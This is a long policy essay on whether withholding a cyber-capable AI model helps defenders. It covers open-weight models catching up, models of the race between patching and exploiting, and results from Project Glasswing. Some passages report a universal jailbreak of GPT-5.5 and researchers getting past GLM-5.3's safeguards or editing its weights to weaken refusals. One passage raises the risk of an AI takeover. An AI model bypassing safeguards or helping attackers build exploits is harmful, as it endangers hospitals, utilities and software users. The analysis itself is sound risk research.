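When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, the security executive Alex Stamos, formerly of Facebook, gave defenders "something like six months", or until early October, before open-weight models caught up in finding bugs. Every ransomware gang, he added in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, could then find and use flaws cheaply without leaving traces for the police. If he meant catching up with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's evidence suggests he was slightly too optimistic, since GLM-5.3 came out in August. If he meant catching up with the best closed model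 at the time, the Vals results suggest that open-weight models still hadn't quite done so in November.

Anthropic's forecast of 2 June looks worse. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class in 6 to 12 months, so December 2026 at the earliest, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. GLM-5.3's weights were public 87 days later. One company isn't "many", so the forecast could still come true as worded. But defenders who planned on having until December to prepare for an unguarded model of this kind lost more than three months.

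AISI's range did better, even though AISI had declined to apply it to the jump in April. If GLM-5.3 did match Mythos Preview, it took 4.7 months, near the lower end of AISI's 4 to 7. But one success doesn't make the range reliable for the next jump. GLM-5.3 came out only about ten weeks after GLM-5.2 and has the same base model. According to *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's public page for the model, all the improvement came from further training, during which cyber skills developed faster than the company expected. If the developer was surprised, outsiders who forecast from past trends are likely to be surprised too.

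### The lag depends on the skill

GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced. It succeeded on AISI's expert-level tasks 71.4 percent of the time, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview and 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4. It also completed the 32-step network attack, which only Mythos Preview had done before, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

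GPT-5.5 did not match Mythos Preview in everything. In later tests, GPT-5.5 completed the network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The difference was largest in exploit building. In results Anthropic described in May, Mythos Preview gained full control through 21 of the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench. The nearest rival on the scoreboard managed 2, and only with special software built around the model.

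Open-weight models also reached Mythos Preview's skills at different times. In June the code-scanning company Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 was in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting flaws in targeted tests, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts when UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it in July. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by July 27. But Kimi K3 gained full control through none of the 41 Chrome flaws, while the best closed models did so through 20 on average. No open-weight model gained full control through these flaws until GLM-5.3.

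| Skill | First model to come close to Mythos Preview | Time after 7 April | Public weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short expert tasks | GPT-5.5 | 16 days | No |
| Detecting flaws in code | GLM-5.2 | About 10 weeks | Yes |
| Completing the network attack at least once | GPT-5.5 | 16 days | No |
| The same | Kimi K3 | About 16 weeks | Yes |
| Building attacks on Chrome's engine | GLM-5.3 | About 20 weeks | Yes |

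"Close" overstates the match in places, since one success in ten is much less useful to an attacker than six. Lawfare describes a similarly uneven result from earlier in the year. Kimi 2.5, an open model from late January, was competitive with closed models from the previous two months on structured security tasks, but lagged behind them at finding and exploiting flaws.

In the table, open models came close at detecting flaws about ten weeks before they came close at building attacks. If that order is typical, defenders who only want to find and repair flaws in their own code can get help from an open model months before attackers can get one that turns those flaws into reliable attacks. Testers who have to prove that a flaw is exploitable must wait as long as attackers do.

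### What ordinary users could do with GPT-5.5

AISI warned that its scores for GPT-5.5, which measure what the model can do, do not necessarily reflect what the public can get from it. The public version refuses to write working attacks, so GPT-5.5 ended the wait after 16 days for people doing ordinary code review and repair, but not for unverified testers whose job is to break into systems.

Such testers have a reason to switch to open models even if those are slightly worse. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini wrote *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* for Hacktron, which sells automated security testing. They object less to explicit refusals than to hidden restrictions that make a closed model worse at security work without the customer knowing why. They tested eight models on a web application whose maintainers had recently fixed 15 flaws, and the open models did only slightly worse than the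 best closed ones.

Attackers may have gotten past the restrictions more easily than unverified testers. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single way of phrasing requests that made GPT-5.5 answer every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked. If a criminal group found a similar method, it may have waited 16 days for something like Mythos Preview instead of 143, while a testing firm that respects OpenAI's terms of service would have had to keep waiting.

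GLM-5.3 gave attackers a much easier route. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor its work. But someone who runs the weights privately can leave out those systems. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They also altered the weights to weaken the refusals, and the model could still do most of its normal work.

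### Two orders of arrival

Suppose that in April a developer expected everyone to wait 182 days for an equivalent model, in line with Stamos's forecast, and that safety value and exclusion cost each accrue at a constant daily rate. Suppose also that the public GPT-5.5 meets 60 percent of lawful users' needs from day 16, and that the other 40 percent go unmet until day 182 because they require exploits and the users' employers forbid Chinese models. These percentages are invented. Attackers get GLM-5.3 on day 143. The table compares this with two other scenarios.

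| What happens | Safety value left | Exclusion cost left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on day 16, open weights on day 143 | 79% | 45% |
| The same, but attackers can jailbreak GPT-5.5 from day 16 | 9% | 45% |
| No GPT-5.5; open weights on day 60, which meet 30 percent of lawful needs | 33% | 80% |

In the first row, a rival with working safeguards arrives first, so the exclusion cost falls by a larger fraction than the safety value and the case for withholding gets stronger. This holds as long as GPT-5.5 meets more than about 23 percent of people's needs. The second row differs only in that the rival's safeguards fail, which reverses the result. A developer deciding whether to keep withholding after a rival's release therefore needs to know how well the rival's safeguards work, which is harder to find out than the release date.

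In the third row, the unguarded model comes first, and lawful users are slower than attackers to benefit from it. Hosting is one obstacle, because GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, and even at one byte each the weights take up 744 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has. A small hospital can rent the model from a hosting company instead, but it may not be allowed to send its code or patient data there, whereas criminals can ignore such restrictions. In June, Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily GLM-5.2 could be made to help with hacking, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

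Lack of skill holds back both attackers and lawful users. Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, to combine two known flaws into an attack on Chrome. Kumari recounts that this took 20 minutes of an expert's attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40 in fees. Lawful experts can benefit just as quickly. The security firm Tenzai used Z.ai's open models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies, according to Metz in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI*. The 30 percent in the table would be far too low for a firm like Tenzai and probably too high for a rural clinic.

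Rules against Chinese technology could keep defenders from using a model that attackers with the same skills and budget can use. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that the open-weight model Hugging Face's staff used to investigate the July break-in was Chinese. A company whose largest customer forbids Chinese models could not have used it, although anyone attacking that company could have downloaded the weights.

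## How much protection can defenders build in a few months?

About 143 days passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The value of that time depends on how fast defenders can use a better AI model to make software safer. They have to find a flaw, patch it and get users to install the patch, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working exploit.

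### A race between patch and exploit

Landolt and colleagues describe a race between attackers and defenders in which a hypothetical developer gives a new AI model to defenders first and to attackers some weeks later. Each side takes one action a week, and its chance of success depends on which model it has. With Mythos Preview, either side has a 31 percent chance per week of finding a given flaw. An attacker who has found it then has a 26 percent chance per week of building an exploit. A defender who has found it has a 31 percent chance per week of writing a patch, and then a 37 percent chance per week of getting the patch through testing. Shipping the patch takes one more week and always works. Users then install it over nine weeks.

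Attackers can also use a published patch to build an exploit, by comparing the old program with the new one to see what changed. Publishing a patch therefore protects the users who install it but exposes those who haven't yet. An attacker with a working exploit can keep using it, but each attack does less damage as more users install the patch.

A step that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average. Adding up the average times for the steps gives the average time each side needs for a single flaw when both have the same AI model and the attacker doesn't use the second route.

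| Model that both sides have | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 23 weeks | 21 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |

With the two older models, the average patch ships before the average exploit is ready, but with Mythos Preview it ships three weeks after. Better models help both sides, though proportionally they help most with building exploits. The weekly chance of building an exploit rises from 4 percent with GPT-4o to 26 percent with Mythos Preview. The chance of writing a patch rises from 9 to 31 percent, and installing it still takes nine weeks.

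When both sides get every new model at the same time, attack frequency rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview (an attacker can strike at most once a week). Defender welfare, which is the damage suffered plus the cost of the defender's own work, counted as a negative number, hardly changes, going from −13.79 to −13.22. Patches also come earlier, so the more frequent attacks presumably hit fewer unprotected users.

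A head start puts defenders ahead of attackers. Defenders with Mythos Preview ship a patch after about 10 weeks, while attackers who still have Opus 4.6 need almost 12 weeks to build an exploit. Defender welfare improves to −9.47, and the frequency of attacks falls from 0.34 to 0.26. Keeping Mythos Preview from everyone would not give defenders this head start, since both sides would still be using Opus 4.6.

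### How much of the work fits into the lag

For a single flaw, Landolt and colleagues solved the model 150 times with success rates drawn at random around their estimates. The median best head start was 12 weeks, and most draws gave between 9 and 15 weeks. In 95 percent of the draws, some head start was better than immediate release. If there are two flaws to fix, the best head start for Mythos Preview is much longer, at 24 weeks, because the defender can work on only one flaw each week.

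A 12-week head start beginning on 7 April would have ended on 30 June, and a 24-week one on 22 September. GLM-5.3's weights came out between those dates, around 28 August. AISI's range for the lag is 4 to 7 months, or about 17 to 30 weeks. A 12-week head start is shorter than even the low end of that range, but a 24-week one fits only if the lag is longer than about five and a half months.

The next table shows how far the defender has got with a single flaw when the lag ends, assuming the flaw moves through the defender's steps at the average speed for Mythos Preview.

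| Lag | Where the patch stands | Users protected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 days (GPT-5.5) | Defender is still looking for the flaw | 0% |
| 8 weeks | Patch is in testing | 0% |
| 13 weeks | Installation began three weeks ago | About 32% |
| 4 months | Installation is well advanced | About 80% |
| 143 days (GLM-5.3) | Installation is complete | 100% |
| 7 months | Installation is complete | 100% |

Shortening the lag from seven months to five would not reduce defenders' protection against this flaw, but shortening it from four months to two would leave everyone unprotected when attackers got the model.

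But even the eight-week lag has some value, because attackers spend those weeks with a weaker model and still need time to build an exploit after getting the stronger one. If they start from scratch in week 12, they need about seven weeks on average, so they finish around week 19, about when the average installation finishes. This helps explain why 12 weeks can be enough for one flaw, although the exact figure also depends on the delay cost Landolt and colleagues chose.

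With two flaws, the 24-week head start gains defenders 3.48 units, or 0.145 units a week. Because 24 weeks is the best choice, a 25th week would add no more than 0.05 units, the weekly cost of delay. The later weeks are therefore worth much less than the average week. If no week adds more than the week before it, a 17-week lag preserves at least 71 percent of the gain, and an 8-week lag preserves at least a third. The cost of delay falls to those same fractions. On that assumption, a shorter lag shrinks the benefit of a head start by no larger a proportion than it shrinks the cost.

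### Weak points in the model

The model includes no rival developers, so attackers get the new AI only when its developer releases it, and a 24-week head start is always possible. In reality, the developer can end the head start early but can't extend it beyond the lag before rivals catch up.

The success rates are also uncertain. They were estimated by simulated experts, five personas of one language model that all read the same benchmark results. The 95 percent figure accounts for disagreement among the personas, but not for a mistake they all share. Landolt and colleagues cite reports that attackers can now turn a patch into an exploit within hours, so their estimate for doing this with Mythos Preview looks far too slow. It is 29 percent a week, which implies more than three weeks on average. The error may not matter much, because their results barely change with this rate and are most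 sensitive to how fast defenders write and test patches.

The model probably allows too little time for installation. Its nine weeks come from software companies' average remediation time of 63 days. But if users install a patch at an even pace over nine weeks, the average user installs it after four and a half. For the average to be 63 days, installation would have to take about 18 weeks. The average patch would then reach its last users in week 28, near the end of AISI's range, instead of week 19.

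The model's biggest gap for comparing costs with benefits is that it has no excluded defenders. Its only defender always gets the new AI model immediately. The delay cost is what the developer loses by keeping the AI model private. Landolt and colleagues had no public data from which to estimate it. They tried values from 0 to 0.5 a week and used 0.05 for their main results. They also assumed that the loss is the same every week, so their results don't show how the losses of excluded defenders change over time. The model overstates the benefit of a programme like Project Glasswing, because defenders outside the programme had to keep using older AI models, as they would have under an embargo. Glasswing began with about 50 partners.

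### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Mozilla is the best-documented success. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported this on 22 May, 45 days after announcing the model. Few defenders are as well placed as Mozilla, which controls the code, has its own security staff, and can deliver updates automatically to most users.

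Other partners also found many flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. A Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times the usual number of patches. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. This total comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. But Anthropic has published no matching count of flaws fixed. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

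There is better evidence about open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. By 22 May, it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws, according to dashboard text quoted at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, the dashboard listed 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects and 629 known patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share of flaws with a known patch had doubled, but only from 6 to 12 percent.

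Many of those 5,087 reports were recent, so a fairer test is the reports that maintainers (the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source project) had already received by May. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, at most 39 percent of the flaws had a known patch more than five months later. At the success rates Landolt and colleagues use, a defender with just one flaw would almost certainly have shipped a patch by then. The comparison is a little unfair to the maintainers, because Anthropic can miss patches published without an advisory. By May it had also sent 1,129 reports without checking them first, at the maintainers' request, and some of those probably didn't need a fix. But a gap this large suggests that the model's success rates for patching are much too high when there are thousands of flaws instead of two.

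VulnCheck, a security company that sells data on vulnerabilities, reports even worse results. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked these numbers against Anthropic's dashboard and found them correct but misleading. The 217 are findings that Anthropic's public ledger marks as "fixed", while the 629 include every finding for which maintainers have published a repair, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report. Outside security firms had also reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 findings, and maintainers can't be expected to have fixed flaws that Anthropic hadn't reported to them.

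VulnCheck's claim about the burden on maintainers is better supported. The curl project, whose data-transfer program is used in many other products, published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner. Its maintainers judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were of low severity, and they had yet to assess the other 9. KIberblick also reports that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had earlier spent hours checking five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos and was left with one low-severity flaw. The people who check these reports would also write the patches. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to report flaws more slowly.

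In May Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview at two weeks, compared with seven weeks for writing, testing and shipping a patch in Landolt and colleagues' model. But Anthropic's average presumably covers only the 75 flaws that maintainers had already patched, out of 530 serious ones reported, so it leaves out the slow cases and understates how long patching takes.

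Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security's public beta, users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over three times the number of known open-source patches after seven months. They used Opus 4.7, which was already generally available. A lot of the repair work therefore depended less on access to the withheld model than on staff with the time and authority to change the code.

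### How many of these repairs count as harm prevented?

Mozilla could have found the same 271 flaws if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Withholding the model helped only because attackers couldn't use it to search Firefox at the same time. B(L) therefore includes only the harm that attackers would otherwise have done by finding and using flaws before users had the patch.

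Attackers might have used only a small share of the flaws that defenders fixed early. VulnCheck has tracked 442 published vulnerabilities that credit Anthropic's work, and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. It takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. If attackers would have ignored nearly all of these flaws anyway, fixing them early prevented little harm. But the number could also be low because the patches arrived in time. To know which, we would need to know what attackers would have done with Mythos Preview in April, and we can't learn that from the count of exploited flaws.

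Findings that VulnCheck marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September to more than 1,600 in November, which suggests that rediscovery is a real risk. Some of the increase may come from better record-keeping, but VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw. If other defenders can find it, attackers can too, and a finding still waiting for a human check when the lag ends will not have protected anyone.

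### Getting the protection to hospitals and utilities

Defenders can do more than patch during the lag, which Toner calls the adaptation buffer. Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into three kinds. *Avoidance* makes harmful use harder or less attractive, for example through international agreements to prosecute cyberterrorists. *Defence* makes an attack less likely to succeed, and includes patching. *Remedy* limits the damage after an attack succeeds, for example through backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting a power grid.

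Much of this work doesn't require the withheld model. Anthropic advises organisations to require a second proof of identity at login and to keep comprehensive logs, because these measures help even if a patch comes too late. A hospital without access to Mythos Preview could have started on them in April. The announcement was a useful warning to such a hospital.

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that a head start helps little if the tools never reach the organisations that most need them. Hospitals, water utilities and ports often run old systems, can't easily take them offline, and struggle to hire security staff. Security companies have little incentive to build products for such a small and fragmented market. Ee and Kraprayoon compare the situation to China's "zero Covid" policy, which gave the country two years to prepare, but too few vulnerable elderly people got vaccinated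 and many died once the policy ended. Ee and Kraprayoon want a government-backed programme that decides which defenders to help first, turns AI models into tools those defenders can run, and sends engineers to install them.

Suppose half the users in the patching model install patches over 9 weeks and the other half over 52, and that a patch ships in week 10. With a 20-week lag, all of the fast half are protected when attackers catch up, but only 19 percent of the slow half are. With a 13-week lag, the figures are 33 percent and 6 percent. Shortening the lag mostly reduces protection among the fast users, because few of the slow ones would have been patched even with the longer lag. If the slow half includes most of the hospitals, the average across all users overstates the protection of the systems where an attack would do the most harm.

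Ee and Kraprayoon wrote six days after Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to operators of power, water and healthcare systems. According to CNA, operators of critical infrastructure have also been able to apply for the lowest tier of Anthropic's new programme since October. This wider access only partly answers the objection, because Ee and Kraprayoon think that access alone isn't enough. A hospital also needs people who can supervise the model and use its results without disrupting patient care.

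A hospital doesn't need to run the model itself if its suppliers do. When a cloud provider repairs its own servers, every hospital that uses them benefits without installing anything. Ee and Kraprayoon accept this, and suggest starting with security and cloud companies that already serve many customers. This approach helps less with software that the hospital runs on its own machines, and not at all with a device whose manufacturer no longer provides updates. For those systems, the head start protects patients only if someone uses the time to replace the equipment or disconnect it from the network.

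Their article assumed that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about eight months, but GLM-5.3 arrived sooner than that. Toner had already conceded that a buffer might be too short for the work required. She worried that new techniques might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 came close to this, since Z.ai made it by further training the same base model it had used for GLM-5.2.

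### Could a delay now leave defenders worse off later?

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on an AI Futures blog, argues that delaying a public release helps prevent misuse in the near term, has unclear effects over roughly one to five years, and is probably bad in the long term. When a model is public, many more people can study its risks and help defend against them. The author thinks a small group of outside partners, such as the members of Project Glasswing, provides only some of this benefit.

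The danger grows if developers routinely delay releases. Suppose they hold back several generations of models and then a rival releases one as good as the latest. Everyone outside the approved group has to cope with several generations of progress at once, without experience of the steps in between. A series of head starts, each worthwhile on its own as far as anyone can see, could therefore leave most defenders less prepared than prompt releases would have. Landolt and colleagues can't test this, because their model covers a single release and fixes each side's skill with a given AI model from the start.

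The author worries more that a company will use a powerful unreleased model to build its successor while the public doesn't know what the model can do. This could make it easier for a misaligned AI system, or a few people who control one, to take over. B(L) measures only the misuse that withholding prevents, so this risk is a separate cost of withholding. Someone who considers it likely could oppose even a delay that clearly reduced hacking.

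In June, the author weighed all the benefits and drawbacks of delay and tentatively concluded that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it, partly because models of that level posed little risk of catastrophe. The delay could still have had a large benefit, because a wave of ransomware attacks on hospitals could do serious harm without being a catastrophe in the author's sense.

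Anthropic also met part of the objection 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, when it released Fable 5, a model of the same class. Anyone could then learn about the general abilities of such a model, until the government's order interrupted access. But outside researchers still couldn't freely study the security skills that the filters blocked, the ones defenders most need to understand.

The author accepts that other developers can use a public model to speed up their research or train their own models on its answers, and calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of public release. If they do, a developer's decision affects the length of the lag as well as what happens during it. Releasing Mythos Preview in April would have let more defenders start work immediately, but it might also have brought an open-weight equivalent sooner than August.

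## What does a short delay do to attackers who can wait?

The attacker in Landolt and colleagues' model tries again every week and never loses interest, but some real attackers eventually give up. An attacker's *patience* is how long they will wait for a capability before giving up the attack. Withholding alone stops an attacker only if their patience is shorter than the lag. Otherwise it postpones the attack, unless repairs block it first.

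### Counting the attackers who give up

Suppose N attackers would use a capability on the day of its release, and a share F(L) of them would give up before a delay of L ended. The delay then stops N × F(L) attackers. F(L) excludes those who switch to another tool and attack anyway.

Take two invented groups of 100 attackers, and a developer who expected a lag of 52 weeks but learns that it will be 13.

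| Group | Give up within 4 weeks | Give up at 26 weeks | Never give up | Stopped by a 52-week lag | Stopped by a 13-week lag | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 30 | 40 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 43% |
| Slower | 10 | 60 | 30 | 70 | 10 | 14% |

If the people without access lose the same amount every week, 25 percent of the exclusion cost remains. The shorter lag therefore strengthens the case for withholding against the hasty group and weakens it against the slower one, though the groups differ only in when 20 people give up. The cost and benefit would shrink equally only if 17.5 of the 70 gave up by week 13 and the same number gave up in each later quarter of the year.

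More attackers may give up early than late. If every remaining attacker has the same chance of quitting each week, more quit at the start because more are left. If 70 of 100 attackers have quit by week 52, about 26 of them, or 37 percent of the 70, would have quit by week 13.

The size of the cut matters too. Shortening the lag from 52 weeks to 27 would let nobody extra through in either group, because everyone who was ever going to give up has done so by week 26. It would also reduce the steady exclusion cost by almost half.

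N × F(L) counts attackers rather than harm, and the people who quit first may be the least dangerous. Suppose each of the 30 early quitters in the hasty group would have done 1 unit of harm, and each of the 40 who give up at 26 weeks would have done 10. The 52-week lag then prevents 430 units of harm and the 13-week lag prevents only 30, so the shorter lag keeps 7 percent of the benefit, not the 43 percent we get by counting attackers.

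### How long do real attackers wait?

The least skilled attackers often rent their tools. Websites called "booters" charge as little as a few dollars a month to knock a target offline by flooding it with internet traffic (a DDoS attack). Their customers include teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam or beat an opponent at a game.

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the websites of the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of DDoS attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent, but that the effect lasted at most about six weeks. Some of the fall may have been seasonal, since attacks often drop around Christmas. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found that an FBI operation against 15 booter sites in December 2018 also reduced attack traffic only temporarily.

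Customers could switch services instead of waiting six weeks, because two major booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, stayed online throughout, and small new ones opened. Some customers probably quit, since 23 of the 48 seized services never came back and the revived sites drew 80 to 90 percent less traffic than before. But we can't tell from the totals whether the old customers returned to attacking or new ones replaced them.

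The comparison with AI is imperfect. Someone who wanted Mythos Preview in April 2026 had no equivalent to switch to, so a larger share of opportunists might have given up. But the booter operation came with arrests and police warnings, which may have scared off people who would otherwise have waited. Fear can matter a lot to this group. Vu and colleagues describe an earlier British campaign that spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts warning that such attacks are illegal. The adverts kept attacks on British targets from growing for six months, but the effect vanished soon after they stopped.

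Ransomware groups, which extort money by locking or stealing data, can plan much further ahead. In late May 2023 a group called Clop stole data from many organisations through a flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a file-transfer program. Kroll's *Clop Ransomware Likely Sitting on MOVEit Transfer Vulnerability (CVE-2023-34362) Since 2021* (2023) found similar activity in victims' logs from as early as July 2021, when someone appeared to be testing the attack by hand. By April 2022 the tests looked automated. The mass theft began on a holiday weekend, almost 23 months after the first test. That is nearly five times the gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3's weights.

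Kroll sells help with such break-ins, but it based its dates on server logs, including internet addresses that others had already linked to Clop. The evidence is weaker that Clop, which waited to use an attack it already had, would also wait for one it didn't have. Clop was not idle, since it attacked users of another file-transfer program, GoAnywhere, in February 2023. A gang like this would presumably keep extorting people by older methods until a better AI model arrived, whether that took 13 weeks or 52.

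State-sponsored groups can wait even longer. One Chinese group, known as Volt Typhoon, broke into communications, energy, transport and water organisations and kept its access to some of their networks for at least five years, according to *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, by the American cybersecurity agency CISA. The group did little there except look around and keep its stolen passwords current. CISA and its partner agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a future crisis or war.

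States can also keep operating while they wait for a better tool. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* points out that mature cyber commands and intelligence organisations still rely mainly on publicly known flaws. A few months without the best AI model would interrupt little of that work.

Some groups without state backing also plan for years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent several years trying to make biological weapons before it released sarin, a chemical weapon, on the Tokyo subway in 1995. We can't infer from one group how many others would persist for so long.

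### Why attackers sometimes hold back

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, built a mathematical model of when to use a means of attack that one already has. This differs from waiting to get one, but it helps to explain whose plans a lag would upset. The model has three main ingredients:

- *Stealth*, S, is the chance that the attack will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
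- *Persistence*, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker doesn't use it now.
- *Stakes* are how much the attacker would gain by using it at a given moment. The attacker knows today's stakes but only the odds of future ones.

The attacker picks a threshold, T, and strikes whenever the stakes reach it. With G(T) as the average gain from a strike and w as the present worth of a gain of 1 a year from now, the means of attack is worth

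V = Pr(stakes ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(stakes ≥ T) × w(P − S)].

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with an example in which the roll of a die sets the stakes, w is 0.9 and stealth is half of persistence. If persistence is only 0.1, an attacker who waits for a six gets a value of 1.09, while one who strikes on any roll gets 3.66, because a flaw saved for later will probably be gone by next year. If persistence is 1, the best policy is to wait for a four or higher, which is worth 7.69, compared with 6.36 for striking on any roll.

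High stealth has the opposite effect from high persistence, because an attacker who expects to keep the tool after using it has less reason to save it for a big occasion. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, had good stealth but low persistence, since it depended on four previously unknown flaws and fixing any of them could have weakened it. Axelrod and Iliev note that its makers apparently used it as soon as they could. However, Axelrod and Iliev estimated its stealth and persistence after the event, so Stuxnet illustrates the model more than it tests it.

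AI models that find flaws lower the persistence of the flaws attackers have stored up. The Council on Foreign Relations page cites a RAND study in which previously unknown flaws lasted seven years on average before discovery, with wide variation. If the risk of discovery is the same every year, persistence is about 0.87, and the attacker in the die example should wait for a three or higher. If AI searches cut the average life to one year, persistence drops to about 0.37, and the attacker should strike on any roll.

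Through most of 2025, reported counts of flaws found by AI were in the single or double digits, but Opus 4.6 found more than 500 and Mythos Preview found thousands by Anthropic's count, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. A head start for defenders may therefore push some patient attackers to use their stockpiled flaws sooner. *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, an online post by a self-described non-expert, raises this possibility but also gives good reasons to doubt it. Mythos Preview may not find the flaws that human experts have stored, and an important target may still be worth waiting for. Attackers who expect to have such a model themselves may also feel less pressure to use up a stockpile they can soon replace.

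How the stakes change over time matters as much as persistence. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that the stakes are roughly constant for criminals who sell stolen card details, and perhaps for terrorists bent on causing harm, so both should attack as soon as they can and continue for as long as they can. Clop doesn't fit this well, because it apparently had its MOVEit attack ready before the GoAnywhere thefts but carried out the two campaigns one after the other. Perhaps it could extort only a limited number of victims at once, or found holiday weekends much more profitable.

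It can be worthwhile for a state to save an attack for a rare crisis, which can matter far more than an ordinary year. A lag disrupts that plan mainly if the crisis happens before the lag ends. If the chance of a crisis is 5 percent a year, a 52-week lag has a 5 percent chance of covering one, and a 13-week lag has about a 1.3 percent chance. Shortening the lag from 52 weeks to 13 therefore leaves almost exactly a quarter of the benefit, the same fraction that remains of a steady exclusion cost. Equal shrinkage is thus a fair approximation for one of the most patient kinds of attacker, provided that nobody repairs anything during the lag.

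### What waiting costs a patient attacker

The best argument that short delays can help against patient attackers is that defenders usually repair something in the meantime. An attacker who waits 13 weeks for a better model may find that the flaw they needed has been fixed. Landolt and colleagues assume an attacker with unlimited patience, so F(L) is zero at every lag, yet attacks still become less frequent when defenders get a head start. Part of that fall comes from repair, and the rest comes from the attacker having a weaker model during the head start.

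Let R(L) be the share of the remaining attacks that fail because of repairs made during the lag. The number stopped is then

N × [F(L) + (1 − F(L)) × R(L)].

The next table applies this to the two groups of 100, with invented rates of repair.

| Remaining attacks that repairs defeat | Hasty group: benefit left at 13 weeks | Slower group: benefit left at 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 14% |
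| 5% after 13 weeks, 40% after 52 | 41% | 18% |
| 30% after 13 weeks, 80% after 52 | 54% | 39% |

With fast repair, a 13-week lag stops 37 attackers in the slower group: 10 give up and 27 fail. A 52-week lag stops 94. Shortening the lag therefore reduces the benefit proportionally less than it reduces a steady exclusion cost, which reverses the result for this group. Slow repair hardly changes the result.

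R(L) may be lower than a count of patches suggests, because the attacker can look for new flaws once the model arrives. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier says to prepare for a world in which previously unknown flaws are "dime-a-dozen". Axelrod and Iliev had already called the supply of such flaws renewable, since new versions of a program bring new mistakes. They cite more than 400 serious problems found in Firefox and more than 800 in Chrome over three years. If a target has hundreds of usable flaws, fixing half of them makes the attacker search longer but may not protect the target. Repair helps most where defenders can find nearly everything the attacker's model would find, or where they redesign the system so that a single flaw no longer lets anyone in.

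### Where repair is slow or impossible

Some equipment will never get a patch. Volt Typhoon hid its traffic by sending it through Cisco and NETGEAR routers that the manufacturers no longer supported. An attacker who plans to use such a router loses nothing by waiting, unless the owner replaces it.

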